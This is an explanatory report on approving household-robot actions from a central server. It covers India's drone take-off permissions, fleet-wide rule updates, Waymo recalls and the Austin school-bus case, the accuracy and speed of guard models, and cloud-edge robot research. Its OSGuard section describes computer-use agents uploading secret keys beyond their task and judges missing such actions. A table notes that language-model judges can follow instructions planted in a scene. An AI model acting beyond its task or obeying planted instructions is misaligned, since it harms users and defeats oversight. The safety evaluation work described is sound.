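India designed a national scheme, "No Permission, No Takeoff", around a similar check. A drone can't take off without a signed and encrypted digital permission called a Permission Artefact, according to Aviation World's *Indian Drone Ecosystem*. Operators get it through Digital Sky, a government platform. Khaitan & Co's *The Drone Rules 2021* (2021), which summarises later rules, calls the feature "hardware and firmware", which indicates that the drone itself performs the check.

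The permission covers a flight, so it is more like an advance approval than a verdict on a single movement. Take-off is a good point to require it because a drone on the ground can safely wait. The enforcement point also only has to keep the motors from starting, whereas a drone that lost permission in mid-air would need a safe way to land.

The policy took effect in December 2018, but few operators used it. Ishwar reported in *No-permission, no-takeoff policy* that two Indian companies, Quidich Innovation Labs and Asteria Aerospace, completed the first compliant flight at Tumakuru in July 2020. The scheme applied to drones heavier than 250 grams, which also needed a registration number. By December 2020, the authorities had issued only 41 numbers, and Aviation World concluded that nearly all drones in these weight classes were flying outside the rules.

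The government then dropped compulsory use of the take-off lock. It published new drone rules in March 2021, which academics, start-ups and users criticised for their paperwork and permissions, according to DeshGujarat's *Govt of India announces Drone Rules 2021* (2021). Under the replacement rules in August, the government could require the lock in future, giving the industry six months to comply. Nishith Desai Associates, a law firm, found that no safety features appeared to be compulsory under the new rules. iSPIRT, an Indian software-industry think tank, had supported the lock in its response to the draft, saying it would greatly improve safety and security.

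The lock still does not appear to be compulsory. The Ministry of Civil Aviation's *The Civil Drone (Promotion and Regulation) Bill, 2025* (2025) would ban making, selling or operating drones that lack mandatory safety and security features. It would also ban tampering with those features, which the government would specify later. The Bill would replace the 2021 rules if Parliament passed it, according to Mondaq's *The Draft Civil Drone (Promotion And Regulation) Bill, 2025*. Kumar (2026), a Kannada-language guide for drone users published by ETV Bharat in September, still described the 2021 rules as in force. Under those rules, pilots need prior permission to fly in yellow zones, but not to fly up to 400 feet in green zones.

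So few compliant drones flew that the scheme offers little evidence of how well on-board permission checks work. It does show that signed permissions give no protection if most machines lack the component that checks them. Installing that component in every machine is much easier for a company that builds its own robots than persuading an industry to install it.

In the drone scheme, too, the situation can change after approval. The Ministry of Civil Aviation's *National Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM) Policy Framework* (2021) lets agencies declare temporary red zones for 96 hours at a time, and lets authorities cancel an approved flight in an emergency. A drone that checked its permission only before take-off would miss either change during flight. The framework provides for messages about new zones and cancellations, but a cancellation works only if it reaches the drone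 or someone who can land it.

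## Applying the same rules to every device

A valid verdict can still be wrong if the rules behind it are wrong. Every robot gets its verdicts from the same server, so the company can change the rules for the whole fleet in minutes, but a mistake in the rules also reaches every home within minutes.

### How fast a rule can change

Take the kettle with the loose lid again, and suppose the company writes a new rule that robots may carry it only when it is at most half full. Every robot in the invented fleet carries one once a day and follows the old rule until the new one takes effect, so:

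trips under the old rule = robots × trips per robot per day × mean delay in days

The company might send the new rule in a software update. If updates take three days on average, because some robots are switched off and some owners delay installing the update, the fleet makes 10,000 × 1 × 3 = 30,000 trips under the old rule. If the company instead changes the rule on the server and the change takes five minutes, the fleet makes 10,000 × 1 × 5/1,440, or about 35 trips, under the old rule.

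Some robots update much later than the average. If updates arrive at random with a mean of three days, 37% of the robots still have the old rule after three days, and about 94 robots still have it after two weeks. Until the last one updates, two neighbours with the same robot and kettle can get different treatment. After an accident, an investigator would also have to find out which rule the robot was following, whereas a server records the version with its verdict.

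A central server also lets the company write rules based on the whole fleet's experience. If a lid fails once in 50,000 trips, a single robot would encounter the problem about once in 137 years, but the fleet would encounter it every five days. Staff can spot the pattern only if the reports are collected in one place. Guidance from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which took effect on 15 July 2026, recommends comparing edge AI devices with a baseline for the device or the fleet, so that unusual behaviour stands out even when it results from a new attack. It also calls for tamper-resistant logs of the AI's actions and people's interventions, so that organisations can learn from near misses. An approval server gathers much of this information because every request and verdict passes through it.

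Waymo restricted all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles on 20 April 2026, the same day that one of them, which was empty, reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be impassable, and drove on at reduced speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator on 6 May, the company used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its vehicles away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It was still developing the permanent fix when it filed the report.

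The vehicles received new limits and maps rather than decisions on individual requests, so this was closer to narrowing an advance approval. Withdrawing permission can take only hours, even when teaching vehicles to handle the hazard takes weeks. The freeway suspension that Hogan reported in November was the same kind of restriction.

### When the new rule is wrong

Suppose instead that someone mistypes the kettle's fill limit, so the new rule lets robots carry it when it is too full. If the company takes two days to notice, the fleet will have made 20,000 trips under the wrong rule.

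Slower updates would not have reduced that number. With the same random delays, averaging three days, the fleet would make about 5,400 trips under the wrong rule before the company noticed, and about 14,600 afterwards while robots waited for the correction. The total is again 20,000, and it would be higher if fewer accidents in the first two days delayed the discovery.

Something similar happened to Waymo in 2025. Its vehicles have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the vehicles predict what other road users intend to do, and Waymo deployed it broadly in mid-September. Some vehicles that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way, or another priority vehicle's, and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

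NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in the number of vehicles passing school buses. On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule. After validating the fix, it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

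Waymo decided to release the fix 38 days after the first known case, and the fix was complete after 56 days. A server change that took effect everywhere at once would have saved at most the last 12 days. The five minutes in the kettle example don't include the time needed to notice a problem, find its cause and test a correction, which can be most of the delay.

A staged release limits the damage from a wrong rule by applying it to a few devices first. The company could give the kettle rule to 1% of the robots on the first day, 10% on the second and all of them on the third. If the company finds a mistake within a day, while only the first 100 robots have the rule, the fleet makes 100 trips under the wrong rule instead of 10,000.

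But if the rule is right, the other robots still make 9,900 trips under the old rule on the first day and 9,000 on the second. The total is 18,900, compared with 35 for an immediate change and 30,000 for software updates. Staging therefore gives up much of the server's speed advantage, and the fleet doesn't have uniform rules for two days. It can also miss a mistake. A fault that appears once in 1,000 trips has less than a 10% chance of appearing in the first 100, so catching rarer faults takes a larger first group. Waymo released its bus fix in stages, and the last of the 12 citations came on 14 November, nine days into the release.

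The company can avoid some of this trade-off by treating bans and permissions differently. Wrongly allowing a device to carry a kettle could scald someone, which is worse than leaving them without tea. It therefore makes sense to apply most bans to every device immediately and roll out most permissions in stages, except where a refusal is itself dangerous, as with urgent medicine.

The server can also test a new rule on real requests while the robots still follow the old one. Staff can then see which of the day's 10,000 kettle verdicts would change before any robot acts on the new rule. The test doesn't show what would happen if robots acted on the changed verdicts, so a staged release is still needed.

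Uniform rules also make mistakes more likely to happen in many homes at once. If 10,000 robots each made one kettle trip a day, judged it independently and were wrong 0.5% of the time, the fleet would make about 50 mistakes a day, and rarely fewer than 30 or more than 70. A shared server with the same average error rate could make no mistakes for 199 days and then be wrong in every home on the 200th. Real fleets fall between these extremes, because robots that run copies of the same model share many of its weaknesses even when each decides alone.

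### Rules, classifiers, language models and people

How often the server misjudges a request depends largely on whether the company uses fixed rules, a classifier trained on labelled examples, a language model that interprets each request, or a person.

| Judge | Suits | Typical mistake | Same answer to the same request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Measurable limits, such as speed, weight or distance | Has no rule for an unusual case | Yes |
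| Trained classifier | Patterns with many past examples | Misjudges scenes unlike its training data | Usually |
| Language model | Requests whose safety depends on context | Misses a hazard, or follows instructions planted in the scene | Not always |
| Person | Consent, exceptions and professional judgement | Misreads the scene or answers in a hurry | No |

Fixed rules are the easiest to inspect, but someone can tamper with them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives the example of an attacker who raises the trigger for a pressure alarm from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch. The rule still runs as written, but the alarm stays silent until the pressure reaches 500. If the company keeps its rules in one central store, changing a single number there affects every device.

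Trained classifiers can recognise things that are hard to define in a rule, such as a person moving erratically, but their accuracy varies. Huang and colleagues tested detectors for unusual objects and unusual human behaviour, each on three datasets. Their measure was the chance that a detector would score a randomly chosen abnormal case higher than a normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. The object detector averaged 0.68 and ranged from 0.84 down to 0.45, which is worse than guessing. The behaviour detector averaged 0.75. Neither average is high enough for a detector to approve risky actions by itself.

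A language model can consider a written instruction, a picture and a proposed action together, so it is the obvious choice for requests that no fixed rule covers. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested how well such models judge the actions of computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. The instructions in the test are harmless, but an agent can carry them out in a harmful way. For instance, an agent asked to upload changes to a software project might also upload a file of secret keys from the project folder.

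The first part of OSGuard contains 324 proposed actions. For each one, the judge receives the user's instruction, a screenshot, a structured description of the screen and the action. It has to label the action as allowed, unrelated to the task but harmless, or unsafe, and it blocks actions with either of the last two labels. Human annotators had the same information and labelled 80 actions as allowed, 116 as unrelated and 128 as unsafe. Fifty-eight of the actions came from tasks to which Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan had added a hazard, such as the file of keys.

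| Judge | Correct on all 324 actions | Correct on the 58 from tasks with an added hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 79.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT 5.1 | 63.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.2% | 43.1% |
| DeAction, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58% | 46.5% |

The best judge overall, Gemini, labelled about 69% of the unsafe actions as unsafe. It blocked some of the others as unrelated, so it let through fewer than 31% of the unsafe actions. Its published scores imply that it let through about 24 of the 244 actions it should have blocked, or 10%, and wrongly blocked about 3 of the 80 allowed ones.

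The results for the 58 actions are much worse. The annotators labelled 31 of them as allowed, so a judge that approved everything would have been right 53% of the time. Only GPT 5.1 beat that, and with so few actions, its lead could easily be due to chance. These cases most resembled an ordinary task with something unexpected in the surroundings, which is when a household robot would most need its actions checked.

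DeAction, an existing guardrail, scored 84% on the test released with it but only 58% on OSGuard. A company therefore has to measure a guardrail's accuracy on requests from its own robots instead of relying on the published figure.

In the second part of OSGuard, an agent carried out 45 complete tasks with added hazards. Each task could be finished safely, and the agent could complete the original version of every task. Without a judge, it finished 28 tasks safely (62.2%) and 17 unsafely (37.8%). Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then had Gemini judge each action before the agent took it. If Gemini blocked an action, it gave a reason and the agent could try again, up to twice. If Gemini blocked all three attempts, the task ended.

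With the judge, the agent still finished 28 tasks safely. It finished 15 unsafely (33.3%), and the judge stopped the other two (4.4%). The agent had previously completed one of those two safely and the other unsafely. The judge also turned one other unsafe result into a safe one. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan suggest that the hazards that mislead the agent are also hard for the judge to recognise.

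OSGuard tests only computer use, so its error rates don't apply to robots. All four judges used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a large model on a server will catch what a smaller one on the device misses.

### The school bus in Austin

People also give wrong verdicts. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a robotaxi that stopped correctly, requested help from a person, and drove on after the person gave a wrong answer.

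At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider, so Texas law required drivers going both ways to stop. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

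An empty Waymo vehicle approached from the opposite direction in the left eastbound through-lane and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo vehicle asked its remote assistance service, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the right eastbound lane. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

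The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its preliminary account doesn't explain the agent's answer. But the sequence of events shows that the vehicle was already in a safe position when it sent the agent its question. Waymo says its vehicles can reject an agent's answer, but this vehicle did not reject the one it received.

Texas law treats every driver who meets a stopped school bus the same way, and the agent was asked about the right fact. The error came from the agent's answer. A central service can give every vehicle the same rule, but it can't ensure that whoever judges the scene sees it correctly, and applying the rule to a wrong fact gives the wrong result.

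The wording of the question may matter too. The agent was asked about the bus's signals, but whether the vehicle drove past depended on the answer. A server-approval request would have named the proposed behaviour, "pass a stopped school bus", and the server could have applied a stricter test, such as requiring two people to agree that the signals were off. It could also have told the vehicle to wait until the bus moved, since a wrong approval could kill a child and waiting takes only a minute or two.

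This happened almost two months after Waymo had finished installing its fix. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reported that school bus cameras had recorded at least 22 such cases in the school year, the latest on 19 December 2025. The school district had asked Waymo in November to stop operating while school buses were running, and a district spokesperson said the company refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo's response to the flood in April suggests that it could have imposed such a limit quickly if it had agreed to.

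Waymo maintained that the November update had "meaningfully improved" its vehicles' performance around school buses (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). It also said its vehicles were safer around the buses than human drivers. Waymo met the school district in December to review data on the buses' light patterns, which suggests it was still looking for weaknesses in how its vehicles recognise them.

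It is not yet clear whether the fix worked. On 9 November 2026, the road-safety regulator began investigating 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents had occurred after the company said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo said it had received no citations since March. A separate NTSB investigation began in January and could take 12 to 14 months, so the final report may not appear until 2027. The NTSB can't order changes, but companies usually adopt its recommendations.

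### Putting the shared rules on each device

A company can also make its fleet consistent by writing the rules centrally and turning them into checks that run on each device. Huang and colleagues built a system for industrial robots that works this way. A language model helps engineers interpret a safety standard during design, but it has no part in decisions once the robot is running.

The engineers give the model the text of ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety of machine controls, and a description of the workplace. The model extracts the quantities that matter and helps to express the requirement as a condition that a computer can check. For a robot working near people, the condition is:

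distance to the person ≥ maximum closing speed × response time + braking margin

The braking margin is 1.5 times the robot's longest stopping distance. Engineers verify this condition before the robot uses it. A mistake they miss would still reach every device, as a wrong rule on a server would. But an engineer can check one line of arithmetic much more thoroughly than a server can judge a request in half a second.

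On the robot, a camera and a small vision model locate people, and ordinary software converts their positions into distances. The robot stops if someone is too close, slows down if they are in a warning zone, and otherwise runs at full speed. Two inexpensive computer boards do this separately and monitor each other, so one can keep protecting people if the other fails.

Huang and colleagues ran the check for 10,000 cycles across three scenes: a single worker in clear view, a partly hidden worker, and several workers at once. The check took 35 to 40 milliseconds on average and 58 at most. Someone approaching at 1.6 metres a second would cover about 9 centimetres in 58 milliseconds. The 10,000 cycles amount to only about six minutes of continuous running, so slower cases might appear in a longer test.

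The team also caused faults deliberately. The system detected a frozen AI processor in 2 milliseconds and a drop in power in 38 milliseconds, but a sensor fault took about two seconds because the designers had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. Restarting a board after a serious fault took about 40 seconds, while the other board kept running. Huang and colleagues present the system as a route towards meeting the standard and don't claim full certification.

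The measurements support using local checks for rules about distance, which a device can measure and compare with a limit. They give less support for using local checks for rules about meaning. The detectors for unusual objects and behaviour were unreliable even on a separate workstation, and the team has not yet moved them onto the robot's own boards. A rule such as "don't open the door to someone pretending to be an engineer" is even harder to reduce to a formula.

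Local rules also go out of date when a device is offline. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that offline operation can delay security patches and human oversight, and that autonomous systems may act faster than people can intervene. It recommends digitally signing rules and models and having devices verify the signatures before loading them. Devices with an intermittent connection should store their logs and send them later.

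The server's advantage over this arrangement depends on how the company delivers the rules. The figure of 30,000 trips assumes that a new rule has to wait for a full software update. If the company sent the rule as a small signed file instead, online robots could have it in minutes. Suppose 9,500 robots receive the file in five minutes and the other 500, which are offline, receive it after three days on average. The fleet would then make about 1,533 trips under the old rule, including 1,500 by the offline robots.

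Those 500 robots couldn't reach an approval server either. If they fail closed, they make no kettle trips until they reconnect, which prevents scalds under the old rule but also means the robots serve no hot drinks. With local rules, they keep working under a rule the company has withdrawn. For behaviours that a device can judge well alone, the server's advantage in speed comes almost entirely from stopping devices that have lost contact.

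## Fitting the verdict into the time available

Even an online robot needs its verdict before the available time runs out, so the company has to know how long its server takes to respond and how much that time varies.

### Where the time goes

The response time has seven parts:

response time = encoding + upload + travel to the server + queueing + judgement + travel back + checking

Encoding means compressing any image and packing the request into a message. Upload time is the size of the request divided by the home connection's upload speed. Queueing is the wait for a free processor at the server, and checking is the enforcement point's work on the verdict.

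Suppose a robot sends a 65-kilobyte request, most of it a compressed photograph, over a connection that can upload 5 megabits a second. A byte is 8 bits, so the upload takes 65,000 × 8 ÷ 5,000,000 = 0.104 seconds. The other times in the table are also invented.

| Part | 65-kilobyte request | 1-kilobyte request | What makes it longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 20 ms | 20 ms | More or larger images |
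| Upload | 104 ms | 1.6 ms | A bigger request, a slower connection |
| Travel to the server | 40 ms | 40 ms | Distance, weak Wi-Fi |
| Queueing | 10 ms | 10 ms | Many requests at once |
| Judgement | 200 ms | 200 ms | A larger model, a longer answer |
| Travel back | 40 ms | 40 ms | Distance, weak Wi-Fi |
| Checking | 5 ms | 5 ms | A slower processor on the robot |
| Total | 419 ms | about 317 ms | |

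Leaving out the photograph saves about 102 milliseconds, if the server can judge the behaviour without it. A judge that is twice as fast would save 100 milliseconds. Moving the server close enough to cut travel to 5 milliseconds each way would save 70 milliseconds, and doubling the upload speed would save 52. Large requests change the order of these savings. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* simulates a robot that sends 5 megabytes with each request, which would take eight seconds to upload on this connection.

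A verdict that took 419 milliseconds would arrive about 10 milliseconds before the falling cup hit the floor. A visitor at the door would hardly notice the same delay. Even if all 200 of a robot's daily requests took that long, the robot would wait only 84 seconds a day. Delay matters most when the robot is already moving or holding something. A robot carrying a pot at half a metre a second covers 21 centimetres in 419 milliseconds.

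### Setting the deadline by the slowest requests

The average response time is a poor guide to whether verdicts will arrive in time. Suppose 98% of requests take 350 milliseconds and the other 2% take five seconds because of Wi-Fi problems. The average is 443 milliseconds, well within an available waiting time of one second, but each robot would still miss four deadlines a day.

Measurements of real software show a similar gap. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a fast filter for requests to language models. One version, running on a data-centre graphics processor, took a median of 41 milliseconds and an average of 53 to check each request. Its 99th percentile was 326 milliseconds, meaning that 99% of requests finished within that time. A company that planned around the average would allow only about a sixth of that.

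The company should instead require a high percentile of the total response time to fit the available waiting time. It can choose the percentile from the number of fallbacks it is willing to accept:

fallbacks per robot per day = requests per day × share that miss the deadline

If 1% of requests miss the deadline, each robot falls back twice a day, for a total of 20,000 fallbacks a day across the fleet. The company would need 99.93% of verdicts to arrive in time to reduce this to one fallback per robot per week. Whether two a day are acceptable depends on what the robot does in each one, since leaving a carpet dirty for an hour is a smaller problem than stopping halfway through handing over medicine.

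The robot has to time the exchange, because a server's log would omit the upload, the verdict's return and every request that never arrived. It should time the exchange as a whole, because the parts often slow down together. Weak Wi-Fi, for instance, delays both the upload and the verdict.

A fleet-wide percentile can hide the homes with the worst connections. A miss rate of 1% could mean that every robot falls back twice a day, or that 100 robots never get an answer in time and the other 9,900 always do. The company should check each home separately and may have to give some robots fewer behaviours that depend on the server.

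A robot with time to spare can request the verdict again, but attempts a second apart are rarely independent, because the problem that delayed the first is often still there for the second. If each attempt had a 1% chance of missing the deadline, both would miss once in 10,000 times if they were independent, and more often if the same problem can delay both.

### How fast a guard model can judge

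A guard model, an AI model trained to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe, can realistically finish within the 200 milliseconds for judgement if it writes very little. *RealGuard* (2026) introduces a guard model that took 27 milliseconds with 1 billion parameters and 57 milliseconds with 8 billion. The paper also reports 29 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters.

Language models generate one token, or piece of a word, at a time, so longer answers take longer. Llama Guard 3 generated about three tokens per decision. Roblox Guard generated about 54 and took 244 milliseconds. The 8-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, took 792 milliseconds. With GuardReasoner as the judge, the 419-millisecond request would take about a second. RealGuard scored slightly higher than GuardReasoner at identifying unsafe requests (82.8 against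 81.0 out of 100), so the extra time didn't improve the judgement in this comparison.

A company that wants an explanation for its records can have the model write it after the decision. *Protect* (2025) describes a guard model that does this, returning its label in a median of 65 milliseconds for text and 107 for images. An approval server could likewise sign and send the verdict first, then add the reasons to the log.

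Guard models can also run quickly near the device. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) tests a chain of checks designed for roadside computers that communicate with vehicles. The chain finished within 118 milliseconds in 95% of cases, against a limit of 150 milliseconds. Large general-purpose models running centrally had 95th-percentile times of 4.07 to 4.77 seconds. Up to one case in 20 could still exceed the limit, which is too many for a robot that requests approval 200 times a day.

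According to *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), safety classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. Reading a language model's internal signals instead of running a separate classifier took 16 to 26 milliseconds, or about 4 if the device was already running the language model for another purpose.

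Much smaller models can respond quickly without a graphics card. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) trains small classifiers to imitate larger guard models. The small classifiers answered within milliseconds on ordinary processors, even when limited to two virtual cores. Compressing the one that generates text to make it faster lowered its accuracy score from 0.503 to 0.467.

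General-purpose language models are slower on such hardware. In *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (2026), the most accurate model took 312 milliseconds to classify each item, and another, with 2.7 billion parameters, took 3,076. That was 3.5 times as long as a model with 3.8 billion parameters took, so a company can't estimate speed from size. These times are only a rough guide to safety decisions because the task was sorting data from newly connected devices.

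Most of these tests used written prompts, and none used a robot's proposed behaviour with a picture of the room. A fast answer may also be wrong. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports that, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the classifier ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless ones were easy to recognise, but only 15% to 31% when the harmless ones were more difficult.

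A small guard model on the device can therefore return a verdict in less than the 80 milliseconds that the example allows for network travel alone.

### The delays that robotaxi companies disclosed

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for the average and worst-case time between a vehicle's request and a person starting to handle it. He also asked how long the vehicle takes to act on the person's answer. Most companies instead gave the one-way delay between vehicle and agent, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

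| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | Not given |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms (median) | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora | Not given | Not given |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Interiano didn't give a figure for Aurora, but said its trucks operate safely without remote staff and would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responded. Tesla skipped the question and said that answering some of the senator's other questions would reveal trade secrets.

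At 50 km/h, a car travels 13.9 metres a second. If messages take equally long in both directions, it travels about 4.2 metres during a round trip to a US centre at Waymo's median latency, and 6.9 metres during one to a centre abroad. In May Mobility's worst case, it travels 13.9 metres. These distances don't include travel while the agent looks and decides. If Waymo's "matter of seconds" for the whole exchange meant five seconds, a car that kept moving at this speed would cover 69 metres.

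The senator is concerned that slow communication could make an agent's advice wrong by the time it arrives. His office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that no research or federal standard has established a limit for remote assistance. Each company has in effect set its own limit.

The companies reply that this limit matters less for remote assistance, because the vehicle keeps control and can reject bad advice. Zoox told the senator that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the agent had seen old images.

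The senator's office doubts these assurances because a Waymo vehicle in Austin followed an agent's wrong answer about a school bus. The office asks whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. Delay seems unlikely to explain the error, since the bus's stop arms were already out when the vehicle stopped and still out when it drove past. The companies' assurances are still weaker than they sound, because a vehicle that requests help when it can't confidently identify what its sensors detect can't reliably reject a wrong answer.

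The figures suggest that 40 milliseconds each way is optimistic for a device on a mobile network. With Waymo's 150 milliseconds each way, the example's total rises from 419 to 639 milliseconds, and with 250 it rises to 839. Only two companies gave a worst case, so the disclosures are little help in choosing a high percentile.

### Checking a predicted path one step at a time

Some delay is unavoidable, but three research systems reduce its effect. Like the robots that learn when to consult the cloud, these systems use the cloud to plan or guide actions, not to refuse them. Their success rates therefore aren't evidence that approval works, but parts of their designs can also be used in approval systems.

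The first sends the robot a short stretch of future movement instead of one command at a time. Nguyen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Policy Orchestration*, have the cloud predict the robot's next few actions and the state that the robot should be in at each step. The robot stores these predictions. Before each action, it compares its actual state with the predicted one:

error = √(sum of (actual value − predicted value)² ÷ variance)

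The values include joint positions and speeds, and object positions. Dividing by the variance, a measure of how much each value normally fluctuates, gives less weight to noisy readings. If the error is within a set limit, the robot takes the action. If not, it discards the remaining steps, stops and requests a new path from the cloud.

The robot needs enough stored steps to keep moving while the next batch is on its way:

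number of steps × time per step ≥ round-trip time

At 50 steps a second, each step lasts 20 milliseconds, so ten steps cover 200 milliseconds. When the predictions hold, the system adds one step to the next batch, up to a maximum of ten. When they fail, it shortens the batch in proportion to the error, so an error of twice the limit halves the number of steps. The robot therefore plans less far ahead in situations that are hard to predict, such as when it touches something.

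Nguyen and colleagues tested the system on a simulated robot arm. The simulator and the prediction software ran on separate computers, with a round-trip delay of 150 milliseconds, give or take 30. The first tests used perfect predictions, taken from expert demonstrations. A robot that requested every step from the cloud never finished stacking blocks or fitting a ring onto a peg within the 600 steps allowed. With stored steps, it finished both tasks every time. Idle time fell from 10.7 seconds to 4.8 on the blocks and to 2.7 on the ring.

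No method completed the hardest task, putting groceries in a cupboard. The new system put away six of the seven items but was idle for 56.5 seconds, slightly longer than the robot that sent a query at every step.

The team also tested the ring task with predictions from trained models instead of perfect ones. Idle time was still more than 60% lower than with a request at every step, and the system threw away about 60% fewer predictions than one that always stored ten steps. The published results for the trained models don't include how often the robot finished the task, and the team hasn't yet tried the system on a physical robot.

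A verdict could usefully include the states the server expects. For example, the server could approve the whole walk from the hob to the sink, specifying the expected path and grip force, and the enforcement point could end the approval as soon as the robot deviated too far from either.

The comparison covers only the values that the designers included. If these describe the robot's joints and the pot but not the people in the kitchen, a child could walk in without changing the error, so the local check is still needed. The simulated arm responds to an error by stopping instantly, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that a real one should slow down gradually to avoid mechanical stress. With a pot of hot water, a sudden stop could also cause the spill that the check is meant to prevent.

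### Separating slow information from fast information

CloudEdgeVLA, the system in *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, divides the work according to how long information stays useful. The goal of putting a toy in a box doesn't change in the next second, but the toy might move. A large model in the cloud therefore supplies information about the task, and a small model near the robot combines it with the current camera image to choose each movement.

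The training makes the system tolerate old information. For each example, the cloud model processes a current image and one from up to 20 steps earlier, while the small model always receives the current image. The system has to produce the same correct action whichever image the cloud model used. This rewards the cloud model for conveying what the two images have in common, mostly the task and its goal, and leaves current details to the small model.

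Tests of CloudEdgeVLA covered four sets of ten simulated tasks, with 50 trials per task and three repetitions. Without delay, it succeeded in 91.7% to 97.9% of trials, depending on the set. When the cloud's information was up to 40 steps old, twice the longest delay in training, it succeeded in 63.8% to 78.0%. None of the four systems compared with it exceeded 6.4% at that delay.

In a small experiment, a real robot arm had to put a toy bear in a box. In half the trials, someone moved the target while the arm was reaching. Each figure below comes from ten trials, so one failure changes it by ten percentage points. VLASH, a rival system, predicts where the robot will be when the answer arrives.

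| Added round-trip delay | CloudEdgeVLA, still target | CloudEdgeVLA, moved target | VLASH, still target | VLASH, moved target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 400 ms | 90% | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| 1,000 ms | 80% | 70% | 0% | 0% |

These delays were added to the system's normal processing and transmission time. The "small" model ran on a workstation with a powerful graphics card, which a household robot might not have. The team says that even the task information could become out of date during a long disconnection, and that a deployed robot would still need timestamps and a local fallback.

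An approval system can divide its facts in the same way. The server can judge facts that change slowly, such as a prescription, a booking or a safety rule, while the device checks facts that change quickly, such as who is standing in the doorway. The server's part of the decision then stays valid for longer, so a half-second delay does little harm.

CloudEdgeVLA's method of acting without waiting is unsuitable for server approval, because a robot could pour the water and receive the refusal a second later. Training a model to cope with old information isn't a safety check either, since even the set of simulated tasks with the best results had a 22% failure rate at the longest delay.

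### Asking where the connection is good

A robot can also move to a place with a strong signal before it asks. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* tests this with a simulated wheeled robot that receives its route from the cloud one waypoint at a time. The robot has to obtain the next waypoint before it reaches the current one. It first estimates how long the exchange will take:

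time to reserve = upload + download + expected computing time + margin

The expected computing time is a running average that gives recent requests more weight, and the margin grows when the estimates have been unreliable. The robot then consults a map of signal strength. It looks for a spot where it can send the request and from which it can reach another spot with enough signal to receive the answer once the reserved time has passed. It chooses the suitable sending spot that adds least to its journey.

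The test used a map built from Wi-Fi measurements in a real building, where parts of the corridors had weak coverage. The simulated cloud took about six seconds to compute each answer. The team tested waypoints spaced 5, 5.5 and 6 metres apart. For each spacing, they ran the robot five times from each of 11 starting points, for a total of 55 runs.

| Method | Runs completed | Requests that failed |
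|---|---|---|
| Choose where to ask | 94.5–100% | 0.14–0.69% |
| Same system without choosing where to ask | 65.5–90.9% | 14.38–19.16% |
| Finish each stretch, then ask and wait | 32.7–41.8% | 43.99–49.46% |

The middle row is the most informative because that version sent its requests just as early and differed only in not choosing where to send them. Sending a request early was therefore not enough if the robot was in a dead spot. Sending requests more often helped, but less efficiently: with waypoints 6 metres apart, a robot that sent one about every ten seconds completed 98.2% of its runs but made 22.5 requests per run instead of 15.5. Choosing the place didn't consistently shorten the journey, since the robot sometimes had to detour for a better signal.

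The results are probably better than a real building would allow. The robot's map matched the simulated signal exactly and never changed, whereas closed doors, people and other devices alter real Wi-Fi coverage. A stand-in for the cloud model supplied the waypoints, so the test also didn't include a real model's errors.

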